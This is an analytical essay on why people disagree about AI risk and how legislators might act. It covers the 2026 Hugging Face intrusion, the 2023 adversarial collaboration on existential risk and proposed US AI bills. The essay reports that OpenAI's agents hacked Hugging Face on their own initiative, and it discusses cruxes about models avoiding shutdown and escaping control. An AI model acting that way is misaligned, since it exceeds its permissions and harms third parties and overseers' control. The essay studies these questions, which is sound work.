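Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says the company's own AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. When staff asked commercial models to help analyze the attacker's activity, the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

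*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Sacks as writing that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini that open source was the fastest way to give all defenders the capabilities they need. Delangue had opposed restrictions on open models before the attack, and his business depends on such models. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called the incident the "strongest case yet" that uneven access to models makes software less secure.

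Forlini's article appeared on July 20, a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had said it didn't know whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one. Sacks and Delangue could fairly say that filters had hampered the investigation, since that was true whoever the attacker was. But they argued for open models as a whole without waiting to learn whether the attacker was using one, which would have made that case look much worse.

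Some later accounts also exaggerated the model's role. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports Hugging Face as saying that it could detect the intrusion only by using the Chinese model. But the company wrote in its own account that it used the model to analyze the logs after detecting the intrusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the attack had already succeeded by then and that the model did not identify the culprit. He accuses Delangue of spin for sharing posts that described the model's work as a heroic stand.

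Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. Perrigo reports that many saw the break-in as a sign of worse attacks to come, especially once open models caught up with the closed ones that carried it out. In his July 27 statement, Amodei kept the position that, by his own account, he had held for many years.

It would be unfair to call either camp resistant to evidence on this basis, because the break-in supported something each believed. Safety filters got in a defender's way and a closed company lost control of its own models, but those models also showed abilities that open models would probably soon have. The break-in would have counted against supporters of open models if an open model had carried it out, and against the other side if an open model had stopped it, but neither happened.

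A few people did say the event had affected them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally." He also said that the company had paused training and that AI developers might have to pace their work. Alexander is puzzled by Altman's surprise, since Altman had long known the arguments that such an event would happen, but welcomes the change. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter and also appeared to endorse *Pacing the Frontier*, so it evidently saw no contradiction between them.

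Alexander's own views of the danger barely moved, for good reason. If a break-in like this is three times as likely when rogue AI is a serious danger as when it isn't, someone already 95% sure of the danger should rise only to 98%, while someone at 20% should rise to 43%, as Ann did after her first trial. The incident should therefore have moved skeptics much more. By Alexander's account, the economist Tyler Cowen was partly reassured by it because it did little damage. Alexander objects that the first symptom of a cancer may be only a mild cough. The low damage is evidence about this attack, but the first example of a growing danger is a poor guide to later ones.

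Members of the public may have been easier to persuade than the participants in the debate. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of the break-in, both groups found catastrophic risks more plausible. Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation, although they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

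This suggests that conservatives had distrusted the messengers more than the message. The evidence is thin, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and reports no figures or control group. Participants also heard about loss of control over a company's models, which is a different issue from whether anyone should be able to download them.

### What a lead of six to seven months means

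On October 16, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, according to Perrigo, people in the industry generally put open models three to six months behind overall.

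Epoch AI's figure is a weak test of whether people resist evidence, because it is so close to what both camps already believed. It is slightly more favorable to defenders than the July figures, though the two came from different tests. Someone could reasonably read the estimate and keep the same opinion of open models.

People who want restrictions can also use this lag to argue that any dangerous ability will be permanently available to everyone about half a year after a company first develops it, while opponents can argue that defenders have half a year to prepare. That is enough time for a company that finds and fixes its flaws in two months, but not for a hospital that takes a year. Delangue and Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI disagree about whether defenders have enough time in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI's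 evaluation found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that testers gave it.

The head start also helps only defenders whom AI companies allow to use it. If closed models refuse to examine an attack, as they did for Hugging Face, a defender may have to rely on an open model that is six months behind. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders special access to closed models, and people on both sides could support that without changing their minds about open weights.

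As with the uplift trials, a fairer test would ask people beforehand what result would change their view. For example, a supporter of open weights might say that a one-month gap would worry him, and a supporter of restrictions might say that a two-year gap would reassure her.

Researchers surveying the wider public should ask separately about the balance between attackers and defenders and about control over the models. They could ask whether successful attacks on hospitals' computers would rise or fall if anyone could download the best models, and ask the same about engineered diseases and political manipulation. They could then ask who should decide which models companies may release. If libertarians and statists differed only on that last question, they would be disagreeing about power. If they differed by the same amount on every kind of attack, motivated reasoning would be a more likely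 explanation, because defense is much harder in some fields than in others.

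## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: why experts did not converge

People who argue about AI rarely say in advance what result would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to do so. Half of them saw a serious chance that AI would destroy humanity this century, and half thought it very unlikely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

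The project used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then agree on what evidence would move each side toward the other. A neutral moderator often enforces the rules.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

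The skeptics read essays that argued for concern about AI, and they questioned specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

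| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried skeptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate explains only part of the concerned group's five-point drop. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

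The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap. When the organizers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned 37 of them into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before or around 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

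The researchers scored each question by how much a participant should expect the answer to improve their forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at *p* and the chance of the crux event at *c*, and would move to *q* if the event happened and to *r* if it didn't. The gain from moving to *q* is *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), and the gain from moving to *r* has the same form. The question's value is the average of the two gains, weighted by *c* and 1 − *c*. The most valuable possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe happens, so they also expressed each score as a percentage of that question's score.

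For example, a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might see a 35% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28%, while its absence would lower it to 15.7%. Learning whether the event happens would be worth about 2% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. The concerned group's best questions about the years to 2030 scored roughly the same.

A separate score measures how much the answer to a question would bring two people's views together. One of the best questions asked whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate it with a typical pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

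| | Chance of the finding | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if found | Catastrophe, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30 if METR found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. If the chance of the finding is 22%, a blend of their two probabilities, the expected gap is about one point smaller than today's. This is the basis for the study's headline figure that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the disagreement. Most of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the abilities.

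Resolving a crux can close almost the whole gap between two people who agree about what an event would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. Blake and Yael disagree about whether it will happen, but the larger problem is that they also disagree about what it would show, and Blake's estimate would hardly change either way.

A low score doesn't prove that either side has a closed mind. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because, as with forecasts of uplift, their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The organizers also asked about cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would have narrowed the gap.

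Participants' predictions of how they would update were shaky. One question described two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median risk estimate if this happened was 37%, well above their starting point, but when they spent about an hour, it was 17%, well below. They also often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet some later lowered their estimates because of new policy attention. People who update less than they predicted may just be bad at predicting their own reactions.

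### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups disagreed because they had failed to engage with each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew, for instance, that skeptics thought killing every human would be very hard. The researchers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right, although a person can summarize an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

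Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement. The concerned group put the chance that the US government would by 2030 require testing of AI systems before release at 80%, and the skeptics put it at 10%, yet the median member of each group said the answer would not affect the risk. Both groups gave a 20% chance that, by 2030, the share of people calling AI a top priority would be at least twice as high in one American party as in the other, and the median participant in each group gave this question no value as a crux either.

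Long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at most economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among skeptics. The table shows when each group expected at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being.

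| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

These are medians, so the columns may not add up to 100%. The groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, and much of their disagreement is about how fast events will unfold.

The two groups were also closer on misuse than on AI acting by itself. The median estimate that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by 2100 was 0.03% among skeptics and 0.5% in the concerned group, a 17-fold difference. For an AI causing extinction intentionally, the medians were 0.02% and 12%, a 600-fold difference. Skeptics thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did (4% against 2%) that misuse would cause a large fall in human well-being. So we can infer little from the widest disagreement about AI risk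 about how far people disagree on misuse, which is the danger that licensing and limits on open-weight models mainly address.

### Worldviews that are not political

The remaining explanation was that the groups differed about more than AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues found many signs of this. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that neat theories tend to turn out wrong. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted demonstrations.

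The two habits of thought can produce very different numbers from the same uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, a skeptic lists four things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, gives each a 50% chance, and gets a risk of about 6%. A concerned participant instead lists four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, also at 50% each, and gets about 94%. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree about which outcome is the default and which requires a chain of events.

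These worldviews are about evidence and history, unlike the ones Kahan measures. We can't tell from a person's place on his two scales whether they trust a six-step argument about machines, and libertarians and statists could belong to either group. People can therefore disagree about AI for a long time, even when they fully know each other's reasons, without politics being the cause.

An epistemic worldview could also be mistaken for identity-protective cognition. If people who distrust long theoretical arguments also distrust ambitious government plans, which often rest on such arguments, a survey would find that libertarians gave lower estimates of AI risk even though nobody was defending a group. Researchers who measure political values should therefore also measure how far people trust theory over precedent. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report their participants' politics, so their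 study can't show whether epistemic and political worldviews go together.

### What has happened to the cruxes

No known publication reports a second round with the same 22 people, and most of the questions run until 2030. Some would change participants' views little, whatever the answer. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved mathematical problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. Skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%.

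By their own estimates, a solution would hardly change either group's forecast. The median concerned participant put the risk at 20% with a solution and about 24% without one, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12% with one and 0.10% without. The gap between the groups would be about as wide as before in either case.

One crux, which has partly come true, was whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents hacked on their own initiative when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI paused training, but that isn't clearly the same as disabling a system.

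The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament, in which all the skeptics took part. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI actually made on four benchmarks, while subject experts gave 24.6%. This counts against the skeptics' expectation of slow change. But across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about long-term risks.

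Newer surveys suggest that superforecasters are moving closer to experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, which halved the gap between them. The scale doesn't measure danger, though, and a person can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without fearing it.

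Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the same panel's later estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe is far more likely than extinction, yet both estimates are below the 20% that the concerned group gave for extinction or permanent collapse. Part of the gap in 2023 evidently came from recruiting people with extreme views.

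### Ignorance, selection or identity

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and tended to believe that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control.

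The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among experts who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

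Ignorance may explain some of the difference, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents will seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals, correlated at only -0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which is about 5% of the variation. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the terms Field asked about circulate mostly among people who already take the danger seriously, so knowing them is partly a sign of belonging to that community.

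The adversarial collaboration tests the ignorance explanation more directly. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned the concerned group's arguments well enough to repeat them, but their estimates moved by 0.02 points. Greater knowledge did not bring people's views closer together in the climate survey either. However, the skeptics were superforecasters, and the machine learning engineers in Field's survey might respond differently to the same reading.

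Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of three texts warning about technology or a neutral news article. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Field suspects that people may be defensive, but only 87 participants got past this stage, about 22 per text. A five-minute excerpt is also a weak test of whether people are open to changing their minds.

Selection seems the best explanation for much of what both studies found. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship program, which also funded the survey. In the adversarial collaboration, the organizers chose people because they disagreed, and the participants' earlier careers had probably rewarded different habits. Superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions that typically stayed open for months, where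 expecting little change is a good strategy. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change. People who choose a career in AI safety have usually already found a theoretical argument about the future convincing.

Identity may still play a part in the disagreement. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, a question that gave the median skeptic no useful information. People in Kahan's experiments likewise accepted or rejected an expert depending on which side he took.

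The Forecasting Research Institute thinks participants more likely treated their peers as a source of information. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. It is sensible to give weight to their change of mind, and to ignore one by people whose reasoning never convinced you. But someone who wanted to keep their friends' respect would give the same answers.

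An experimenter could separate the two motives by first showing participants all the evidence that had persuaded their peers. Those who still found it unconvincing would have less reason to follow their peers, who would know nothing they didn't. The experimenter could also have half the participants forecast in secret and half under their own names. If people followed their peers mainly when others could see their answers, they would be protecting their standing in the group.

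## Deciding who controls AI when evidence does not settle the dispute

Legislators will vote on licensing and open-weight models long before anyone establishes why people disagree about AI risk. Some may still be tempted to use identity-protective cognition as a reason to ignore the other side.

A belief can be true even when a person holds it because of their values. If a man says that misuse uplift is close to zero because he hates the idea of licensing, and would have said so whatever the trials found, his opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1. It should not lead anyone to raise or lower their own estimate. Anyone who predicted no uplift in Active Site's laboratory trial, even for a bad reason, came closer to the result than the median forecaster.

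Suspicion of bias also applies to both sides. Someone who wants a stronger state has as much reason to overrate uplift as a libertarian has to underrate it, and Ditto's meta-analysis found about equal bias among liberals and conservatives. A senator who discounts every opinion that might be motivated, including her allies', still has the trials and forecasts to consider and a decision to make.

### Should experts overrule the public?

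Legal scholars debated a similar problem in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006. In *Laws of Fear*, the law professor Cass Sunstein had argued that the public misjudges many dangers because it relies on mental shortcuts. For example, people tend to overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which are easy to picture, and underestimate deaths from heart disease. Sunstein wanted experts whom politicians can't easily pressure to set the rules by weighing costs against benefits. He wrote that democratic governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders."

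Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that many of these supposed blunders express values. They argued that people's fears reflect their idea of a good society, so experts who disregard the fears also disregard that idea. They conceded that this might be the best defense of Sunstein's plan, since disregarding those ideas would keep the law out of bitter fights over whose way of life it endorses.

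In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) answered that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited human reasoning. People pick up fears from those around them, and those fears can be mistaken. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) insisted that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such fears. But they admitted they were unsure when such beliefs deserve respect, and said they had overstated their case if they seemed to want respect for all of them, however wrong. Neither side, then, wanted governments to act on clear factual errors.

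Sunstein's plan works best when experts agree and the public doesn't. The situation with AI is closer to the reverse. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, while the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were still far apart after eight weeks of debate. An agency that turned to experts would have to choose which ones, and that choice would largely determine the answer it got.

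Cost-benefit analysis also needs a price for each kind of harm. Economists often estimate the value of avoiding a small risk of death from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. There is no equivalent wage for living under a government or company with sole control of a powerful AI system, which is the harm that libertarians and many egalitarians fear most. An analysis that left out this harm would in effect price it at zero.

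The hardest problem for Sunstein's plan is that an expert agency with power over AI would itself centralize control. In a dispute about how much of a chemical is safe, both sides can in principle accept an environmental agency as referee. People who fear concentrated control of AI can't accept a powerful AI regulator in the same way, because whether to have one is part of the dispute.

Kahan's position has the opposite weakness. A dislike of state control deserves to be heard in a democracy, but an estimate of uplift isn't more accurate because it reflects that dislike. If legislators gave weight to each group's estimate out of respect for its values, a group could gain influence by exaggerating.

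Kahan and his colleagues also made a stronger claim, that people who learned their factual beliefs were biased would mostly keep their policy preferences because they would think the same values justified them. Keeping the preference is hard to defend in the case of pollution, because a person who accepts that a chemical is making the neighbors ill and still opposes any limit on it seems not to care about the neighbors. But someone who accepts that uplift is large and still opposes licensing may worry that whoever issues the licenses will endanger the same people. Sticking to a policy after changing one's mind about uplift is therefore not a sign of bad faith.

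Researchers have done little to test whether people's identities shape their opinions of AI. Wang (2026) registered an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in which 600 to 800 people would reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither, then say which AI policies they support and divide $100 among four organizations that deal with AI's effects. The registration gives no results. Wang calculates that a sample of this size can reliably detect only large differences between identity groups, of about half a standard deviation or more. The policy questions cover inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so the results may have little bearing on uplift.

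### How much of the gap is about facts

A disagreement over policy can be divided into a part that evidence could change and a part that it couldn't. In a hypothetical example, there are two camps of equal size, and each has its own estimate of *p*, the chance that uplift is large. Some members of each camp would vote for licensing if they knew uplift was large, and some would vote for it even if they knew uplift was small. The camp's support for licensing is then *p* times the first share plus (1 − *p*) times the second.

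| | Chance that uplift is large | Support if it is large | Support if it is small | Support now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0.2 | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Camp B | 0.7 | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |

The camps' levels of support are 66.5 points apart. If Camp A adopted Camp B's view of the facts, its support would rise to 38%, closing about 30% of the gap. If Camp B adopted Camp A's view, its support would fall to 67%, closing about 26%. The rest of the gap comes from values, which would lead the camps to vote differently even if they agreed on the facts. If a perfect trial convinced everyone that uplift was large, the camps would still be 45 points apart.

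A trial could decide a vote on licensing even though it would leave the camps at least 45 points apart. In a vote that includes all the camps, licensing would now get about 51%. Support would rise to 72.5% if everyone learned that uplift was large and fall to 35% if everyone learned that it was small.

The example's split between facts and values is rough. It counts some disagreement about other facts as disagreement about values. Half of Camp A opposes licensing even if uplift is large, and some of them may think licensing wouldn't work, because a Chinese company can publish a model's weights without an American license. The example also assumes that Camp A would raise its estimate if the evidence called for it. If Camp A's members chose 0.2 because they dislike licensing, evidence would close less than 30% of the gap.

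A pollster could fill in a table like this one with real answers by asking people how likely they think large uplift is, how they would vote if it is large, and how they would vote if it isn't. People don't always predict their own reactions well, as the 2023 collaboration showed, so a careful pollster would also show some of them an actual trial result and check whether they respond as they predicted.

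### Voting on the values and letting a trial decide

In the example, a majority would favor licensing if uplift were large and oppose it if uplift were small. A legislature could write that condition into law, so that licensing takes effect only if a specified kind of trial finds uplift above a specified level.

Their disagreement about the facts would make the two camps more willing to accept such a law. Camp A thinks there is a 20% chance that licensing will ever take effect and Camp B thinks the chance is 70%, so each expects to get most of what it wants.

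A law like this commits people only to what they will do, so Camp A could go on thinking that the trial was a fluke and still be bound by the law. The 2023 collaboration doesn't contradict this idea. One of its best cruxes would have closed only about 5% of the disagreement, but the participants were predicting what they would believe.

The trigger is hard to write. Active Site's trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A law that required a statistically significant result from a trial of that size would have failed to take effect about two times in three even if AI had doubled the odds. A larger trial would be less likely to miss a real effect, but it costs more and takes longer. Someone also has to decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger, and the camps will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about licensing. Still,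 they would be bargaining over a number, so they could compromise on one in between.

Timing is also a problem because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If developers may publish weights during the trial, the law could take effect too late to matter, but if they have to wait, Camp B gets what it wants until the trial ends. Setting a deadline for the trial and letting developers publish after it would limit that advantage.

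This approach also requires legislators to argue about values in public, as Braman and Kahan recommended for gun control in 2003. There isn't much evidence that this reduces conflict. Idaho's bill on pretrial software suggests the opposite, since it passed only after its sponsor dropped the part about racial bias. Asking about conditions may be less inflammatory than asking who is right about the role of the state, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

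### Changing the messenger or the remedy

If people reject a finding because of who reports it, an obvious response is to have someone from their own side report it. The nanotechnology and vaccine experiments support this approach, but a more recent experiment is less encouraging.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, recruited 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans in September 2025. Each participant chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and then had a conversation of up to four exchanges with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed.

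Conversations that ran against expectations had the clearest effects. Kim and colleagues measured how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the other. Compared with people whose own party's chatbot agreed with them, this gap shrank by about 7% when their own party's chatbot disagreed, mostly because they felt cooler toward their own party. It shrank by about 11% when the other party's chatbot agreed, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Both groups also came to see the parties as closer together on the issue.

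However, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations changed participants' own positions on the issue. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still saw a larger gap between their own view and their party's than the comparison group did.

A fellow partisan who delivers an unwelcome argument is close to what advocates of trusted messengers have in mind, but here the messenger had no measurable persuasive effect. It was a hard test, because participants had picked issues they cared about and a chatbot playing a Republican is a poor substitute for a real one. In the vaccine experiment, where the subject was new to people, corrections from their own leaders did change beliefs. Beliefs about uplift probably resemble beliefs about the new vaccine more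 than they resemble long-held political opinions, which is a reason to find credible messengers in both parties soon. The chatbot's effects faded, which suggests that these messengers would have to repeat themselves.

Another response is to attach a remedy that doubters can accept, as the solution aversion and geoengineering experiments did for climate change. The best candidate for AI is probably private auditing. Andrew Freedman of the AI governance group Fathom called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" on whom the government can rely. He was endorsing the original FRONTIER Act, one of the proposals now before Congress, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Someone who distrusts regulators may find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous if private firms do most of the checking.

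The same remedy could have the opposite effect on egalitarians, who may distrust auditors that compete for the AI companies' business. As in the geoengineering experiment, a remedy that makes one camp more open to the evidence can make the other less open. The auditing also has to work, since auditors who can't recognize a dangerous model would reassure people without making them safer.

### Rules that both camps can support

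In 2007, Kahan made the more ambitious proposal that lawmakers write laws that each group can see as an expression of its own values. Lawmakers usually try instead to keep contested values out of their arguments. Kahan drew on experiments in which people judged arguments more fairly after writing a short essay about a value or a group that mattered to them.

His example was a French law that allowed abortion in an "emergency." The word acknowledged the conservatives' objection, but the law didn't define an emergency, and nobody could question a woman's statement that she was in one. The law won broad acceptance, yet its opponents had gained little beyond the word. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required companies to publish safety plans but nobody checked whether they followed them.

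American states have settled on publication requirements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after the controversy over California's failed bill SB-1047, state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks even though the federal government had turned against state regulation. Legislators may agree on these rules because the rules suit everyone's values or because they require little of anyone. Jacobson and colleagues suspected that some earlier state laws required little.

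Groups that already want regulation can agree on more than publication. In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published on September 16, organizations as different as Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for standards that the government would set and enforce, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. They called these measures the minimum. The letter is good evidence that left and right can want the same law, but it doesn't show what would persuade people who distrust regulators.

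### The three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

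Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law, so Republicans who object to it are objecting to what their own party's administration already does.

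Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Three representatives from each party had introduced an earlier version in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have required audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with duties that depended on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

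The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill published by two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

One way to test whether a provision depends on the disputed facts is to ask whether someone would still want it after becoming convinced that AI gives little extra help to people who want to cause harm. The answers below are judgments, because no pollster has asked people this question.

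| Provision | Proposals | Still wanted if uplift is small? | Value question that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | SAFE AI, July version of FRONTIER | Yes | How much companies may keep secret |
| Approval before release | MONITOR | Only by people with other fears about AI | Whether to trust the government with a veto |
| Power to block dangerous models | All three | Probably, as a reserve power | Who decides what counts as dangerous |
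| Liability for models' unintended actions | SAFE AI | Yes | Who should pay for accidents |
| Limits on growth in capabilities | SAFE AI | Only by people who fear losing control of AI | How much progress to give up for safety |
| Freedom for states to go further | All three | Yes | Whether Washington or the states should decide |

Incident reports are the easiest to defend to both camps because they provide some of the evidence the camps lack. In the invented example, Camp A and Camp B are both unsure about uplift, and many of their members would change their vote if they learned more. Better information helps everyone except people who are already certain or whose vote wouldn't change.

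Liability has a similar advantage, because its cost rises with the harm that occurs. If AI systems rarely hurt outsiders, developers will pay little, so a skeptic and a pessimist can both support liability without agreeing on the danger. Buterin, who distrusts central authority, would start with liability for much the same reason. But Hashim and colleagues describe the draft as covering things that models do without anyone intending them, which would fit the Hugging Face break-in better than someone deliberately using a chatbot to plan an attack. Liability also could not cover the damage from a pandemic, because no company could pay for it.

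The case for licensing depends most on misuse uplift and the offense-defense balance. If uplift is small, or if defenders gain more from new models than attackers do, requiring approval for every advanced model would delay useful tools for little benefit. A version of the MONITOR Act that took effect only after a trial found large uplift might win some votes from people who share Camp A's position, though it would lose some from people who think the danger is already clear.

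The limits on capability growth depend on a different disputed question, whether people will lose control of AI systems. Hashim and colleagues say that this part of the SAFE AI Act would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. In the 2023 collaboration, the two groups disagreed far more about AI wiping out humanity on its own than about people misusing it to do so. The Act's boldest provision therefore depends on the question that informed people disagree about most.

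The sponsors argue mostly from loss of control and from principle. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites warnings from experts and "rogue collusive AI agents." *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, as saying that "no industry gets to police itself." Accepting that principle doesn't depend on what the uplift trials find, so a trial won't persuade someone who rejects it.

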